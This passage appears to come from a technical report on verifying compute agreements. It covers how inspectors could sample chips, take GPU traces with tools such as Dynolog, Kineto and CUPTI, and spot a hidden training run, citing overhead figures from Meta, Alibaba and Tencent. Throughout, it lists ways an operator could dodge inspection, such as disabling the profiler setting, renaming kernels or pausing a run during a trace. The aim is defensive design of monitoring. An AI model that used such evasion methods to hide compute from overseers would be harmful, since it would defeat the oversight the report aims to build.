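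The inspector also has to keep past recordings from revealing when a chip is safe from inspection. If the agreement promised exactly one recording of each chip per month, the operator would know that a chip, once recorded, would not be recorded again until the next month. It could then move the hidden run onto chips that had already been recorded.

Kennelly describes how Google dealt with a related problem when sampling requests for memory. Recording every hundredth request, for example, would probably miss the rare large ones. Recording a request each time programs had asked for a fixed number of bytes almost worked, but produced biased statistics. Google switched to Poisson sampling, which spaces samples randomly, so that the chance of a sample in the next moment is always the same, however long ago the last one was. If an inspector chose visits this way, a chip the inspector had just recorded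 would be as likely as any other to get the next visit. Some chips would get several visits and others none, but the operator could not tell which.

### Common costs and one rare run

Companies use profilers to find inefficiencies that recur. In Meta's best-known example, an engineer studying Strobelight data noticed that a heavily used part of one of the company's largest advertising services was copying some data unnecessarily. Adding an ampersand fixed the problem, and Meta estimates that this saved the equivalent of 15,000 servers a year. The mistake was easy to find by sampling because thousands of servers were constantly making the unnecessary copy.

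Even tools designed to find small changes depend on repetition. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta finds service slowdowns that are tiny on any one server but recur across many. Together, these slowdowns would waste millions of servers if nobody caught them.

*Penrose* expresses the same dependence as a formula. Its profiler records one in every N kernels on each GPU, starting at a random point. The chance that it records a particular kernel of an application at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^u, where u is the number of users running that application, or the number of separate runs. With N at 100, the chance is more than 99.99% for 1,000 users but less than 10% for ten. The design therefore relies on many users running popular applications. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, it covered over 99% of applications within eight hours, but the applications came from a standard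 test suite and the simulation did not include anyone trying to hide one.

A hidden run might occupy a single group of chips once, so an inspector who misses it cannot count on another chance to find it. Engineers can also tolerate misses because inefficiencies are common and recur. Wang and colleagues report that 23% of their traces showed some known kind of inefficiency, and if Alibaba's engineers overlook one this week, they can find it the next. In a fleet that obeys an agreement, an inspector would expect to find no violations, however many traces they collected. A successful inspection would produce a long list of traces with nothing forbidden in them, and its value would depend on how likely the inspector was to catch a hidden run if there had been one.

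### Chips, servers or jobs

The inspector also has to decide whether to sample single chips, whole servers or whole jobs. Google and Meta sample machines because they usually want to know about everything on a machine, including how its programs interfere with one another. But Jnagal, Eranian and Rogers (2019), in *Scaling performance profiling infrastructure for data centers*, report that when many programs share a machine, profiles lose much of their accuracy if Google's engineers try to divide the machine's samples among the programs.

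Large training runs usually use every chip in their servers, because chips in the same server can exchange data faster than chips in different ones. If an inspector finds one chip of an eight-chip server working on such a run, the other seven almost certainly are too. Profiling all eight gives the inspector more information about the run than profiling one, but adds almost nothing to the chance of finding it.

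Suppose the fleet's 10,000 chips are in 1,250 eight-chip servers, and the inspector can take only 80 traces in a month. The hidden run again uses 1,000 chips for half the month, which is 5% of the fleet's time. The table gives the chance that at least one trace records part of the run.

| How the inspector uses 80 traces | Run fills 125 servers | Run uses one chip in each of 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
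| 80 random chips, each at a random moment | 98% | 98% |
| All eight chips of 10 random servers, each server at a random moment | 40% | 99% |

Drawing single chips and drawing whole servers both collect an average of four traces from a run that fills its servers. But whole servers yield those traces in groups of eight, so most months the inspector gets none. Drawing whole servers works slightly better than drawing single chips if the operator scatters the run, but scattering would slow the run because its chips would have to communicate over slower connections.

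Single chips are therefore the better unit to sample for finding a run, unless each visit is expensive. The inspector can also draw a server and then record one random chip in it, which is equivalent to drawing single chips if all the servers hold the same number of chips.

When machines have different numbers of chips, drawing them with equal probability can leave much of the fleet under-inspected. Some newer systems join 72 chips in one rack. Suppose an operator has 1,000 eight-chip servers and 100 such racks, and its machine list counts each rack as one machine. The racks hold 47% of the chips but would receive only 9% of the draws, and an operator would naturally put a large training run on them. The inspector can fix this by making each machine's chance of selection proportional to its number of chips.

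Drawing jobs creates a similar problem. Suppose the operator's scheduling software lists 5,000 jobs in the month, including the hidden run. If the inspector draws 80 at random, the chance of picking the hidden run is only 1.6%, although that run uses 5% of the fleet's time. Google's engineers saw the same effect with memory, where recording every hundredth request would tend to miss the large ones. The inspector could make each job's chance of selection proportional to its size, but the operator supplies the list and could leave the hidden run off it or understate how large it was.

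Sampling by job is a sensible way to check declared runs. If an operator declares 20 runs, drawing chips at random will produce many traces from the largest and perhaps none from the smallest. The inspector can instead record each of the 20 at a random moment and compare the trace with the declaration. An agreement that requires declarations would need both methods. The inspector would reserve some traces for declared jobs and draw the rest from all the chips on the list, including those the operator reports as idle.

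## Taking a trace from a running GPU job

Once the inspector has picked a chip and a time to sample, someone has to record what the chip is doing without stopping its job. Meta's engineers do this every day, and the company has published many of the tools they use, so an outsider can follow the procedure from start to finish.

### Why a CPU profiler misses most GPU work

A server's CPU launches kernels by putting them in a queue called the command buffer. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes* for its profiling library, the CPU waits only when the buffer is full. A stack sample may therefore show the CPU launching one kernel while the GPU is still running a much earlier one. The sample does not show which kernel the GPU is running or how long that kernel takes.

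Meta's *AI Observability* (2023) describes Gpusnoop, a CPU tool that attaches to CUDA functions on a running machine and records each kernel launch and the GPU memory that the program requests and frees. It uses BPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system, so nobody has to change the job's code. An inspector could use Gpusnoop to learn which kernels a job launches and when, but not when those kernels run on the GPU.

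Nvidia's CUDA Profiling Tools Interface (CUPTI) supplies the GPU timings. Nvidia's list of what it can record includes the start and end of every kernel and memory copy, every CUDA call on the CPU, and many hardware counters. CUPTI puts CPU and GPU times on the same clock and gives each kernel a correlation number that links it to the call that launched it. It writes records into memory buffers supplied by the profiling tool, and drops records if the tool supplies too few buffers.

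Older chips need extra software steps to time each kernel. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do the timing in hardware, which Nvidia expects to be more accurate and to add minimal overhead. At launch, the feature could not attach to a running program or work with confidential computing, a mode that protects data on the chip from the machine's owner. Nvidia expected to remove both limits, which matter for inspection because an inspector would usually arrive mid-run and an operator with secrets might insist on confidential computing.

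Attaching a profiler to a running program can also trigger faults. CUDA 13.5 fixed one that could freeze a program if CUPTI attached while several of the program's threads were launching kernels. An operator running one job on thousands of GPUs could cite such faults as a reason to refuse to let a profiler attach.

### One request, step by step

Two of Meta's published tools carry out the request. Kineto is a library inside PyTorch that operates CUPTI, and Dynolog is the daemon on each machine. A remote request goes through these steps:

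1. Whoever starts the training job first sets an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, to KINETO_USE_DAEMON=1. PyTorch then loads Kineto at start-up, and Kineto registers with Dynolog.
2. A background thread in the training process keeps checking with Dynolog for requests.
3. An engineer on another machine sends Dynolog a command, which can name a particular job or process. Dynolog looks for matching PyTorch processes and replies with the number it found, how many were already busy with a trace, and where the files will go.
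4. Kineto picks up the request the next time it checks. The request contains a start time, a duration and options, such as whether to record the sizes of the matrices.
5. Kineto warms up by setting up its data structures. This can slow the job badly for several seconds, so Kineto waits until the job has settled before it starts recording.
6. Kineto collects records from the CPU and the GPU and keeps them in memory in a compact format. When the recording ends, a background thread writes them to a file, often on a shared drive.

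Dynolog can trace a running GPU job without the owner having to change its code or restart it. Before Dynolog, engineers who wanted a trace of CPU and GPU together had to edit the program and probably relaunch it (Coutinho, *Dynolog*, 2022).

Dynolog can take a trace from a training process only if the process has registered with it and checks for requests. According to PyTorch's *Add an option initialize kineto profiler on start up*, unless an environment variable is set, PyTorch loads Kineto only when the program itself starts a profile, so no thread checks for outside requests. This suits a company whose engineers want traces of their own jobs, but it lets the operator of a hidden run avoid a trace by leaving one setting off.

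### Finding where a step begins and ends

By default, Kineto records for a fixed time. The request in PyTorch's *Enable profiler connection to daemon during init for cpu only jobs* sets the duration to 500 milliseconds. That would cover only a quarter of a two-second training step, and a trace started at a random time might fall entirely within the backward pass.

A longer recording is more likely to contain a whole step, but it must be at least twice as long as a step to guarantee one. If steps take two seconds, a three-second recording that starts at a random moment has only a 50% chance of containing a complete step. An inspector who doesn't know how long the steps are would have to base the recording length on a high estimate.

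PyTorch solved this by counting training steps. Nearly every step ends with an optimizer update, and PyTorch's optimizers all share the same base code. PyTorch's developers added a hook there, a point where extra code can run, to notify Kineto each time an optimizer finishes. An engineer can then request a trace by number of steps instead of milliseconds. Engineers commonly want three to five steps, according to Dynolog's *On-demand Profiling For PyTorch application*.

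Some programs use several optimizers, each of which would report the same step. To avoid counting the step more than once, PyTorch's *KinetoStepTracker* keeps a separate count for each source and uses the highest. If two optimizers have each run 100 times, the count is 100, not 200.

If Kineto cannot count steps, it records for a fixed time instead. An inspector should not treat this as evidence that no training is under way, because an operator could write an optimizer that doesn't use PyTorch's base code, and the hook that counts steps would never run.

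### Recording the same steps on every GPU

A large job runs as many processes, called ranks, usually one per GPU. To find out why a job is slow, engineers often need traces of the same steps from many ranks. Suppose eight GPUs train together and one finishes its backward pass 20 milliseconds late. The other seven have to wait for it before they can exchange results, so their traces show a long exchange. Only the slow GPU's trace shows the cause, and engineers might miss it if that trace came from a different step, when the GPU was on time.

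Meta's system starts the profilers on different machines at the same time. *Datacenter-Scale Analysis and Optimization of GPU Machine Learning Workloads* (Wesolowski, Acun and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system also synchronizes their warm-up. Meta then combines the results into one timeline, a process it calls stitching. The published version of the system includes a script that finds which machines are running a job and sends a request to each. The script gets the list from SLURM, a widely used program for assigning jobs to machines.

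Each rank writes its own trace file. AMD's *PyTorch Profiling a Distributed Workload* warns that ranks writing to a single file would overwrite one another's results. The guide also suggests recording only selected ranks to reduce the amount of data. OLMo-core, a library for training language models, profiles only the first rank by default, according to its *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.profiler*.

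An inspector looking for a hidden run would need a trace only from the rank on the sampled chip, and Dynolog can limit a request to one process. If that trace suggested a hidden run, the inspector could then use traces of the same steps from other chips. GPUs in the same run exchange results at the same moments, so matching exchanges would suggest which chips were working together.

### What a trace contains

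Kineto writes traces as JSON, a common text format, and free viewers can display them as a timeline. Each kernel's entry gives its name, start time and duration, the GPU and queue it ran on, and its correlation number. The table shows a few entries, with simplified names, from an invented 310-millisecond training step on one GPU. A real step might have thousands of entries.

| CPU launches it (ms) | GPU starts it (ms) | Duration (ms) | Event on the GPU | Part of the step |
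|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | copy from main memory | Loading the batch |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | matrix_multiply | Forward pass, first layer |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | softmax | Forward pass, first layer |
| 24.0 | 91.6 | 0.4 | cross_entropy | Forward pass, measuring the error |
| 24.7 | 92.1 | 0.9 | matrix_multiply | Backward pass, last layer |
| 24.8 | 93.0 | 0.9 | matrix_multiply | Backward pass, last layer |
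| 75.0 | 272.0 | 26.0 | all_reduce | Exchanging results with other GPUs |
| 76.2 | 298.1 | 0.5 | adamw_update | Optimizer update |

The CPU launches the last of these kernels after 76 milliseconds, but the GPU takes 310 milliseconds to finish the step. A CPU profiler would mostly show the CPU waiting for the rest of the step. It would also be misleading about the kernel that measures the error, because the CPU launches that kernel 67.6 milliseconds before the GPU runs it.

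The pattern of training is visible even without the last column. The forward pass takes about 90 milliseconds and the backward pass about 180. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the layer's weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. The GPU then exchanges data with the other GPUs and runs a group of optimizer kernels before the sequence repeats.

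The file also contains framework ops, the operations PyTorch itself carries out, such as multiplying matrices or adding two arrays. One op may launch several kernels. Engineers can add more detail, such as the Python functions that called each op, the memory it used and the sizes of its inputs. These options are off in the example request above.

PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020) also describes a setting that uses a formula to estimate the FLOP of matrix multiplications and some convolutions, which may help an inspector enforce a FLOP threshold. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. Adding up these estimates gives an estimate of the FLOP that one GPU performs in a step. The total for the run also depends on the number of GPUs and steps.

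Nobody can read thousands of these files by eye. Meta's engineers use a library called Holistic Trace Analysis to divide each GPU's time into computing, communication, memory operations and idle time, and to list the kernels that take longest. An inspector could use similar software to sort traces so that an analyst need only look at the unusual ones.

### Meta's system in 2021

Meta, then called Facebook, built these tools for a fleet of eight-GPU servers that mainly trained models. Wesolowski and colleagues describe a system that continuously read counters from nearly every job and took traces of particular jobs.

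The counters covered cycles, instructions and how many threads were active on each of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its computing. Nvidia's counters could overflow in less than a second, so the software read them at least twice a second. When too many reads ran at once, each could take over a second, which also led to overflows, so the engineers allowed only one process per GPU to collect counters. A daemon logged the results every 10 seconds by default, which was often enough to show long phases, such as each pass through the training data, but not steps shorter than 10 seconds.

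The engineers chose not to sample the counters, because complete coverage was more accurate and simpler to process, and the overhead rarely exceeded 1%. But they warned that GPU utilization, a popular measure, can be misleading because it gives the share of time in which the GPU is running anything at all. A kernel with a single active thread registers as 100% utilization, although it uses less than 0.01% of an Nvidia V100's computing capacity. An inspector who relied on this measure could mistake a nearly idle chip for a busy one.

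Engineers could take a trace of any job at any time from a web page. One trace showed a program copying data in tiny pieces, so it spent most of its time on the fixed overhead of starting each copy. The engineers moved the work into a single GPU kernel, which made that operation 200 times faster and the whole job 3.5 times faster. Another job had only eight CPU threads to prepare work for its eight GPUs. Raising the number of threads to 64 increased the job's speed by 40%.

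Wesolowski and colleagues wanted GPU experts to be able to examine any job without its owner's help. This is the closest the industrial system comes to an outside inspection, although the experts and job owners worked for the same company.

### What "periodic" meant

The 2021 system took traces "on-demand" and also periodically, but Wesolowski and colleagues give no interval. In Meta's 2023 account, a trace could start when a person or program asked for it, when an event occurred, such as a counter crossing a threshold, or through a setting that repeated the recording "at a certain cadence", which Meta does not specify. Some training frameworks also requested a profile automatically for every job they created.

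By then Meta was running tens of thousands of AI jobs a day and collecting tens of thousands of GPU traces a day. This shows that a large company can collect as many traces as an inspector would probably need, but the figures are too rough to show how often Meta traced any one job.

Meta has not published a schedule that an inspector could copy, but Dynolog accepts a request at any moment. An inspector could therefore pick times at random and send requests through the same channel.

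### Sampling individual framework ops

PyTorch also supports event sampling across a fleet. Its *Features for large-scale deployments* (2019) describes callbacks, code that runs when a framework op starts and when it finishes. A callback receives the op's name and, optionally, its inputs. Running extra code for every op would add overhead, so the job's owner can set a sampling probability. PyTorch's example uses 0.01, so the callback runs for about one op in a hundred, chosen at random.

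Suppose a training step has 8,000 framework ops. If the profiler records each op with a 1% probability, it would record about 80 per step and, after 300 steps, about 95% of the ops at least once (1 − 0.99^300). An analyst could then find ops that belong to the backward pass or the optimizer, but would have to piece together the order of a typical step from hundreds of steps. The times would also be less useful than those in a trace, because a CPU callback measures how long it takes to launch GPU work, which may be much shorter than the work itself.

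This method needs more cooperation from the operator than a trace request does. It is meant for companies that build their own copy of PyTorch or can link extra code into it, and PyTorch recommends registering the callbacks once, when the program starts. An inspector would have to persuade the operator to run a modified version of PyTorch on every machine, and then check that the operator had done so.

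### Continuous profiling in 2026

PyTorch's profiler still works mainly in short recordings, which a program can repeat on a schedule. To record two steps in every thousand, for example, it can wait 997 steps, warm up for one and record two. If the program sets no limit on the number of cycles, the schedule repeats until profiling ends.

In 2026, a user asked on PyTorch's forum for a way to profile continuously. The request, *Supporting Continuous Profiling in PyTorch Profiler*, notes that the profiler keeps all its data in memory, so memory use grows with the length of the recording. It proposes writing the records to disk as they arrive and sampling the Python stacks to reduce overhead. The user knew of a continuous profiler for CUDA from Polar Signals, but it is a separate product.

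By May 2026, PyTorch's documentation described a CUPTI-based option that can finish writing a trace outside the training thread, so the program does not have to stop while it saves the file. But PyTorch (2026) did not list continuous profiling among the main features of version 2.14, released in September. That version extended Flight Recorder, which records exchanges between processes, to any communication software. Engineers use Flight Recorder to find out why a job has stopped responding. Regular exchanges are also a sign of distributed training, so this smaller record might help an inspector who could not get a full trace.

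### What the method depends on

Meta's procedure works only if the job registers with the daemon. PyTorch has handled this since version 1.13, but a program written directly in CUDA would need its own code to do so. Without that code, Gpusnoop could still record the program's kernel launches, but not timings from the GPU.

The environment variable also has to be set before the job starts, and Dynolog has to run with an option that lets it communicate with PyTorch. An operator can turn off either one. Dynolog can also read GPU counters, every 10 seconds by default, which does not depend on registration. If the counters showed a busy GPU but no process answered a trace request, the inspector would at least know which GPU to ask about. The section "Handing the profiler to an outside inspector" covers what happens if the operator does not cooperate.

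The daemon must be running on the same machine as the job and accept requests over the network. On a cluster without Dynolog, a script can start it with the job, but then the person launching the job decides whether it runs. Another profiler can also prevent a trace. Dynolog's replies include a count of processes already busy with a trace, and since CUDA 13.0, CUPTI has been able to identify the tool already in use when a new one fails to connect. An operator could use its own profiler as an excuse for missing traces.

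Finally, the chip's maker has to provide something like CUPTI. According to its documentation, Dynolog reads GPU counters only on Nvidia chips, although Meta has internal software that covers other kinds. AMD supports PyTorch's profiler on its GPUs through ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. Huawei also supports remote requests. CANN's *KINETO_USE_DAEMON*, documentation for Huawei's Ascend chips, describes a tool that uses the same environment variable and can trace PyTorch training without code changes, though for other kinds of work the programmer has to add a few lines.

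Google has its own tools for TPUs. Wesolowski and colleagues describe two modes that existed by 2020. A profiling mode recorded detailed traces for short periods, while a monitoring mode could follow a whole job but tracked only idle time, matrix unit use and how long each step took. XProf, described in the previous section, now takes remote requests too. An inspector of a fleet that includes TPUs would need access to Google's tools as well as Nvidia's.

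Support for newer chips varies. PyTorch's *Profiler Integration* (2025) explains that a chip maker must write a plug-in that passes its kernel records to Kineto. Without one, PyTorch can time framework ops but cannot trace kernels. Torch-Spyre's *PyTorch Profiler on Spyre* lists communication between chips as not yet supported on the Spyre accelerator. A trace from a Spyre chip would therefore leave out the exchanges that help show whether the chip is part of a larger run.

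## Choosing how much to record, and what it costs

An inspector with access to a GPU has to decide how much to record. Counters can run all the time with almost no overhead, while traces usually cover only a few seconds. Some companies now trace kernels all the time, which leaves no gaps between visits but produces far more data. Companies have published overhead measurements for each method, but they tested very different jobs, on two to several thousand GPUs, so the percentages are hard to compare.

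### Counters all the time

Meta's counters covered nearly every job in its fleet and rarely slowed a job by more than 1%. Counters also produce little data. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings a second add up to 777,600 numbers per GPU per day, or about 3 MB at four bytes each. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce about 0.3 TB a day, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Wesolowski and colleagues judged how well a job used its GPUs mainly by the share of time each streaming multiprocessor had any work and the average number of 32-thread groups it was running. An inspector could tell from these measures whether a GPU was idle, lightly loaded or full, but could only infer a backward pass from patterns in the load.

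Counters could also help an inspector check the traces. An operator that noticed a trace request might pause a hidden run during the recording. Continuous counters would show the GPU working at full load for hours, going idle when the request arrived, and resuming half a minute later. The inspector could then return to that GPU, provided the operator could not edit the counter log.

### Short traces now and then

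Meta's traces typically lasted a few seconds. The warm-up could slow a job badly for several seconds, but after that the job usually ran less than 5% slower. Wesolowski and colleagues worried more about distortion than lost time, because a profiler that changes the timings can hide the real cause of a slow job. An inspector who only wants to recognize a training step can tolerate some distortion, since the kernels still run in the same order. Google's XProf documentation lists similar slowdowns during profiling, typically under 5% on GPUs and under 1% on TPUs.

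More detailed recordings can have much higher overhead. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Alibaba Cloud has run for a year and a half on a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. The system times every training step, and if the average time of the last 50 steps is more than 5% above the recent best, it records all the job's GPUs at once for 20 seconds. It collects Python functions, kernels and 10,000 hardware readings a second, about 3 GB of data per GPU. Two production jobs, on 3,072 and 3,400 GPUs, kept their normal speed during the recording, but training then stopped for about 20 seconds while the profiler prepared and saved its data.

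The engineers also tried seven smaller setups. Steps took up to 16% longer during recording, and the pause afterwards lasted 10 to 28 seconds. The worst slowdowns came from splitting small models across many GPUs, a setup that Guan and colleagues say nobody uses in production. Each GPU then runs a larger number of shorter functions, so the profiler has more to record and the CPU has more to do.

Guan and colleagues removed an unnecessary format conversion from PyTorch's profiler, which cut data preparation time by a third. They also found that the profiler left some of its code attached to the job after recording ended, which could slow kernels, so their system now clears it. An inspector would have to do the same, since an operator could fairly complain if a 20-second trace slowed a job for the rest of the month.

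Alibaba's customers all accepted the pause, but it happened only once, when their job was already running badly and they wanted help. According to Guan and colleagues, most customers cannot tolerate periodic profiling. An inspector would ask for repeated recordings of healthy jobs, which would not benefit the operator.

Interrupting inference does less harm. Wang and colleagues tested Herschel, Alibaba's inference profiler, on servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. While it recorded, users waited less than 0.5% longer for the first piece of a reply and less than 7% longer for each later piece. Most of the slowdown on the larger model came from tracing the GPU, and without GPU tracing the slowdown stayed below 1.5%. At the highest rate the engineers saw, a 30-second recording produced about 265 MiB. PyTorch's profiler, with its optional details switched on, would have produced up to 2.5 GiB in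 the same time.

Wang and colleagues also attached and detached the profiler 50 times without a hang or an interruption. This is encouraging, but 50 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 6% (at 95% confidence). An operator with 20,000 GPUs working on one model would want many more trials.

### Kernel traces all the time

PyTorch's profiler is a poor choice for continuous tracing. In the test that Tencent's engineers describe in *ARGUS*, it lengthened steps by 20% to 44% and eventually crashed the job, because it kept the whole trace in memory until the memory ran out. Nvidia's Nsight Systems did worse. On eight GPUs, the model's calculations began producing invalid numbers at the tenth step, and on 32 GPUs the job froze. Neither problem occurred without Nsight Systems.

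Tencent's system uses three recorders. One gets the start time and duration of every kernel from CUPTI. Another puts markers in the GPU's queue to time each forward pass, backward pass, optimizer update and exchange between GPUs. The third samples the Python functions running on the CPU. Kernel tracing made each step 1% to 2% longer, and the other two added almost nothing. The system saves time by reusing a fixed set of memory buffers and passing full ones to a background thread. If that thread falls behind, the system drops data instead of slowing the job, although the engineers have not yet seen this happen in production.

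The overhead test covered 1,000 steps of one model on 8 and then 32 GPUs. Tencent has also run the system for more than six months on a cluster of over 10,000 GPUs, but *ARGUS* gives no overhead measurement at that scale. Overhead could be higher there, because if the profiler occasionally delays GPUs at random, a larger job is more likely to have at least one late GPU in any given step. But the engineers expect overhead to shrink as models grow, because the GPU then spends more of its time computing.

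To avoid wasting effort, Tencent's system traces only processes that look like training workers, which it recognizes partly by their command lines. An operator could hide a run by starting it with an unusual command, or try to overload the background thread so that the system dropped the data. An inspector's version would have to trace every process that uses the GPU and keep a record of everything it dropped.

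*FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces overhead by recording only matrix multiplications, exchanges between GPUs and a few selected Python functions. It records the first two because they dominate the training of large language models. Ant Group has run the system on more than 6,000 GPUs. On 1,024 H800 GPUs, it slowed language-model training by 0.43% on average and training of a recommendation model by 1.02%. This is better evidence about large jobs than Tencent's test on 32 GPUs. In a test on 16 GPUs, it produced at most 0.78 MB of data per GPU per step, compared with about 200 MB for PyTorch's profiler with all options on.

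The weakness of this approach for inspection is that someone has to list in advance what to record. An operator could write its own matrix multiplication, which would not be on the list, and the trace would then show a gap although the GPU was busy. Cui and colleagues already measure such gaps to help engineers find slow code that the system does not record. An inspector could take a complete trace when a GPU shows large gaps under a full load.

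*SysOM-AI* describes an Alibaba system with an even wider reach, which has run on more than 80,000 GPUs for over a year and produces about 400 TiB of data a day, or roughly 5 GiB per GPU. Its engineers put the overhead below 0.4%, but they measured this on two GPUs training a small model and averaged only 20 steps. When the profiler sampled the CPU's functions at the normal rate, training ran 0.33% slower, which is no more than the variation with sampling turned off. At the highest rate, it ran 1.72% slower. The test suggests that sampling the CPU slows training only slightly, but it gives little idea of how much tracing GPU kernels would slow a job with thousands of GPUs.

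Google has added a "flight recorder" to its TPU profiler. According to Google's *Advanced TPU Optimization with XProf* (2026), it records continuously to a circular buffer, overwriting the oldest data, and uses about 7 microseconds of CPU time per packet. Engineers wanted it because short traces can miss intermittent problems. An inspector could also use it to request a recording of the last few seconds instead of the next few. Pausing a hidden run when the request arrived would be too late, because the recording would already exist.

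### How to shrink a trace

Tencent's three recorders produce about 10.6 MB per GPU per training step, including 10 MB of kernel records. A more compact format reduces the total to 443 KB. The system then summarizes the kernel records in 2.7 KB, about 1/3,700 of their original size.

It can do this because training is regular. A kernel at a given place in the step takes nearly the same time each time it runs, and on every GPU with the same role in the job, so storing every repetition separately adds little information.

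One average per kernel would lose too much, though, because a kernel can do jobs of different sizes at different points in the step. Suppose a GPU runs one communication kernel 300 times in a minute, with 200 runs taking about 1 millisecond and 100 taking about 8. The median is about 1 millisecond, and it would stay the same if a faulty cable doubled the long transfers to 16 milliseconds.

Tencent's system therefore sorts the durations into clusters first:

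1. It takes the logarithm of each duration, because the times can range from microseconds to seconds.
2. It draws a smooth curve of how common each duration is by adding up a small bell curve for every kernel run.
3. It cuts the curve at its valleys, and ignores a valley if there are too few runs on either side or if the clusters would be too close together.
4. For each cluster, it keeps the number of runs, the median duration and the 99th percentile, which only 1% of runs exceed.

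In the example, six numbers replace 300. They might describe one cluster of 200 runs with a median of 1.0 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 1.1, and a second of 100 runs with a median of 8.0 and a 99th percentile of 8.4. A faulty cable would show up as a change in the second cluster. The engineers estimate that a typical GPU has about 100 combinations of kernel and queue, with two clusters each, so it would send only about 200 cluster records a minute.

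The summaries also allow comparisons between GPUs. The system rebuilds an approximate curve for each cluster by assuming the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. The bell curve's standard deviation is (ln p99 − ln p50) / 2.326, where p50 is the median, p99 is the 99th percentile, and 2.326 is the number of standard deviations between them. The system then measures the area between two GPUs' cumulative curves. A GPU whose curve lies far from those of its peers is probably faulty. An inspector might use the same measure to look for GPUs working on the same run.

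Summaries lose the order of the kernels. A summary might list an optimizer kernel by name, but an operator could rename it. Tencent preserves the order by also storing the complete traces, so that engineers can open the few they need. An inspector could do the same, or could take only the summaries if the operator wanted to protect a model's design (see "Handing the profiler to an outside inspector").

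The raw volume is uncertain. At Tencent's rate of about 15 steps a minute, 10 MB per GPU per step comes to 1.5 TB a minute for 10,000 GPUs. Elsewhere, *ARGUS* estimates 6 to 60 GB a minute for a job of that size. The difference matters less for the compact traces and summaries, whose sizes Tencent's engineers measured directly.

The table compares the methods for a fleet of 100,000 GPUs, assuming each GPU runs 15 steps a minute. The figure of 100 traces a day is only an example, and the section "Calculating how many traces catch a training run" shows how many an inspector would need.

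| What the inspector records | Slowdown | Data per day | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on every GPU | Rarely above 1% | 0.3 TB | How hard each GPU is working |
| 100 short traces, one GPU each | Up to 16% during the recording, then a pause of up to 28 seconds | 0.03 to 0.3 TB | Every kernel in order, on 100 GPUs |
| Summaries from every GPU | Under 2% | 40 TB | Which kernels ran, how often and for how long |
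| Full traces from every GPU | Under 2% | 960 TB | Every kernel in order, on every GPU |

### Detail inside a kernel

Some tools also record what happens inside each kernel, with much higher overhead. *Xtrace* (2026) timed two such tools on the same three production kernels. One made the kernels 3.8% to 28.4% slower and the other 11.8% to 75.6%. The tools need some of the chip's registers, its fastest storage, to hold their measurements, and the kernel needs those registers too.

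An inspector should not normally need this much detail, but kernel traces may become less informative. According to *Xtrace*, developers increasingly use fused kernels, which combine computing, memory access and communication in one program. A trace might then show one long kernel instead of a matrix multiplication followed by an exchange with other GPUs.

CUDA graphs cause a similar difficulty because they launch many kernels with one call, and a profiler must do extra work to trace each one. In *Cuda graph profiling questions*, Keren noticed significant overhead after turning on this tracing. The reply on Nvidia's forum confirmed that the software method adds overhead and said that hardware timing on Blackwell chips reduces it significantly.

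### How long the recording must be

A recording twice as long as a training step is sure to contain one step from start to finish, but an analyst may not need the work in that order. A recording exactly one step long may start midway through one backward pass and end midway through the next, but it still contains a whole step's worth of forward and backward work, and usually an optimizer update.

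The optimizer update is short, so a recording can easily cut it off or miss it. If a piece of work takes e seconds and recurs every s seconds, a recording of L seconds that starts at a random time will contain all of it with probability (L − e) / s, capped at 100%. In the previous section's 310-millisecond step, the backward pass, exchange and optimizer update take 218 milliseconds together, so a 500-millisecond recording has a 91% chance of containing the whole sequence.

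Real steps can be much longer. The table uses four jobs that Guan and colleagues and the *ARGUS* engineers describe. In each cell, the first figure is the chance of recording a whole step, and the second is the chance of recording a whole optimizer update, assuming the update takes 4% of the step, as in the 310-millisecond example.

| Job | Step | 5-second recording | 20-second recording | 30-second recording |
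|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video model, 3,072 GPUs | 3.5 s | 43% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Video model, 3,400 GPUs | 10.5 s | 0% / 44% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 GPUs | 22 s | 0% / 19% | 0% / 87% | 36% / 100% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 10,000 GPUs | 30 s | 0% / 13% | 0% / 63% | 0% / 96% |

A five-second recording, the length Gargiulo and Kulp used for their power measurements, would be too short for the largest of these jobs. If an inspector counted a recording as training only when it contained a complete optimizer update, 87% of the five-second recordings that landed on the 10,000-GPU job would not count. The inspector would need more than seven times as many recordings to compensate. A 60-second recording would contain a complete update from any of the four jobs.

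A recording that misses the optimizer update can still show signs of training. Large jobs often split each batch into micro-batches and run a forward and backward pass for each one before updating the weights. In one of Tencent's jobs, on about 4,000 GPUs, the forward and backward work in each step took 11.2 seconds, but the backward pass for one micro-batch usually took about a tenth of a second. A two-second recording would probably show several backward passes and no optimizer update, so an analyst who required the update would discard good evidence.

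Guan and colleagues found that the pause after a recording generally grows with the number of functions the profiler has recorded, so extending their recording from 20 seconds to a minute could lengthen the pause to about a minute too. An inspector could offset this by leaving out details such as Python functions, which reveal little about whether a GPU is training.

Another way is to measure the step first. Guan and colleagues' system detects the calls that load a batch of data and update the weights. After the same sequence of calls has occurred ten times, the system can identify where each step begins and ends. It relies on PyTorch's functions, though, so it has the same weakness as Kineto's step counter. An inspector could instead look for a regular rise and fall in the counters, if the steps last long enough for the readings to show it.

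Faults can make any of these choices unsuitable. In another of Tencent's jobs on about 4,000 GPUs, slow machines lengthened the normal step from about 4 seconds to more than 200. A 60-second recording during that slowdown might have shown most GPUs waiting.

### Why one slow GPU slows the whole job

When an inspector's recording slows one GPU in a training job, the other GPUs wait for it. The GPU time lost is roughly the delay multiplied by the number of GPUs in the job.

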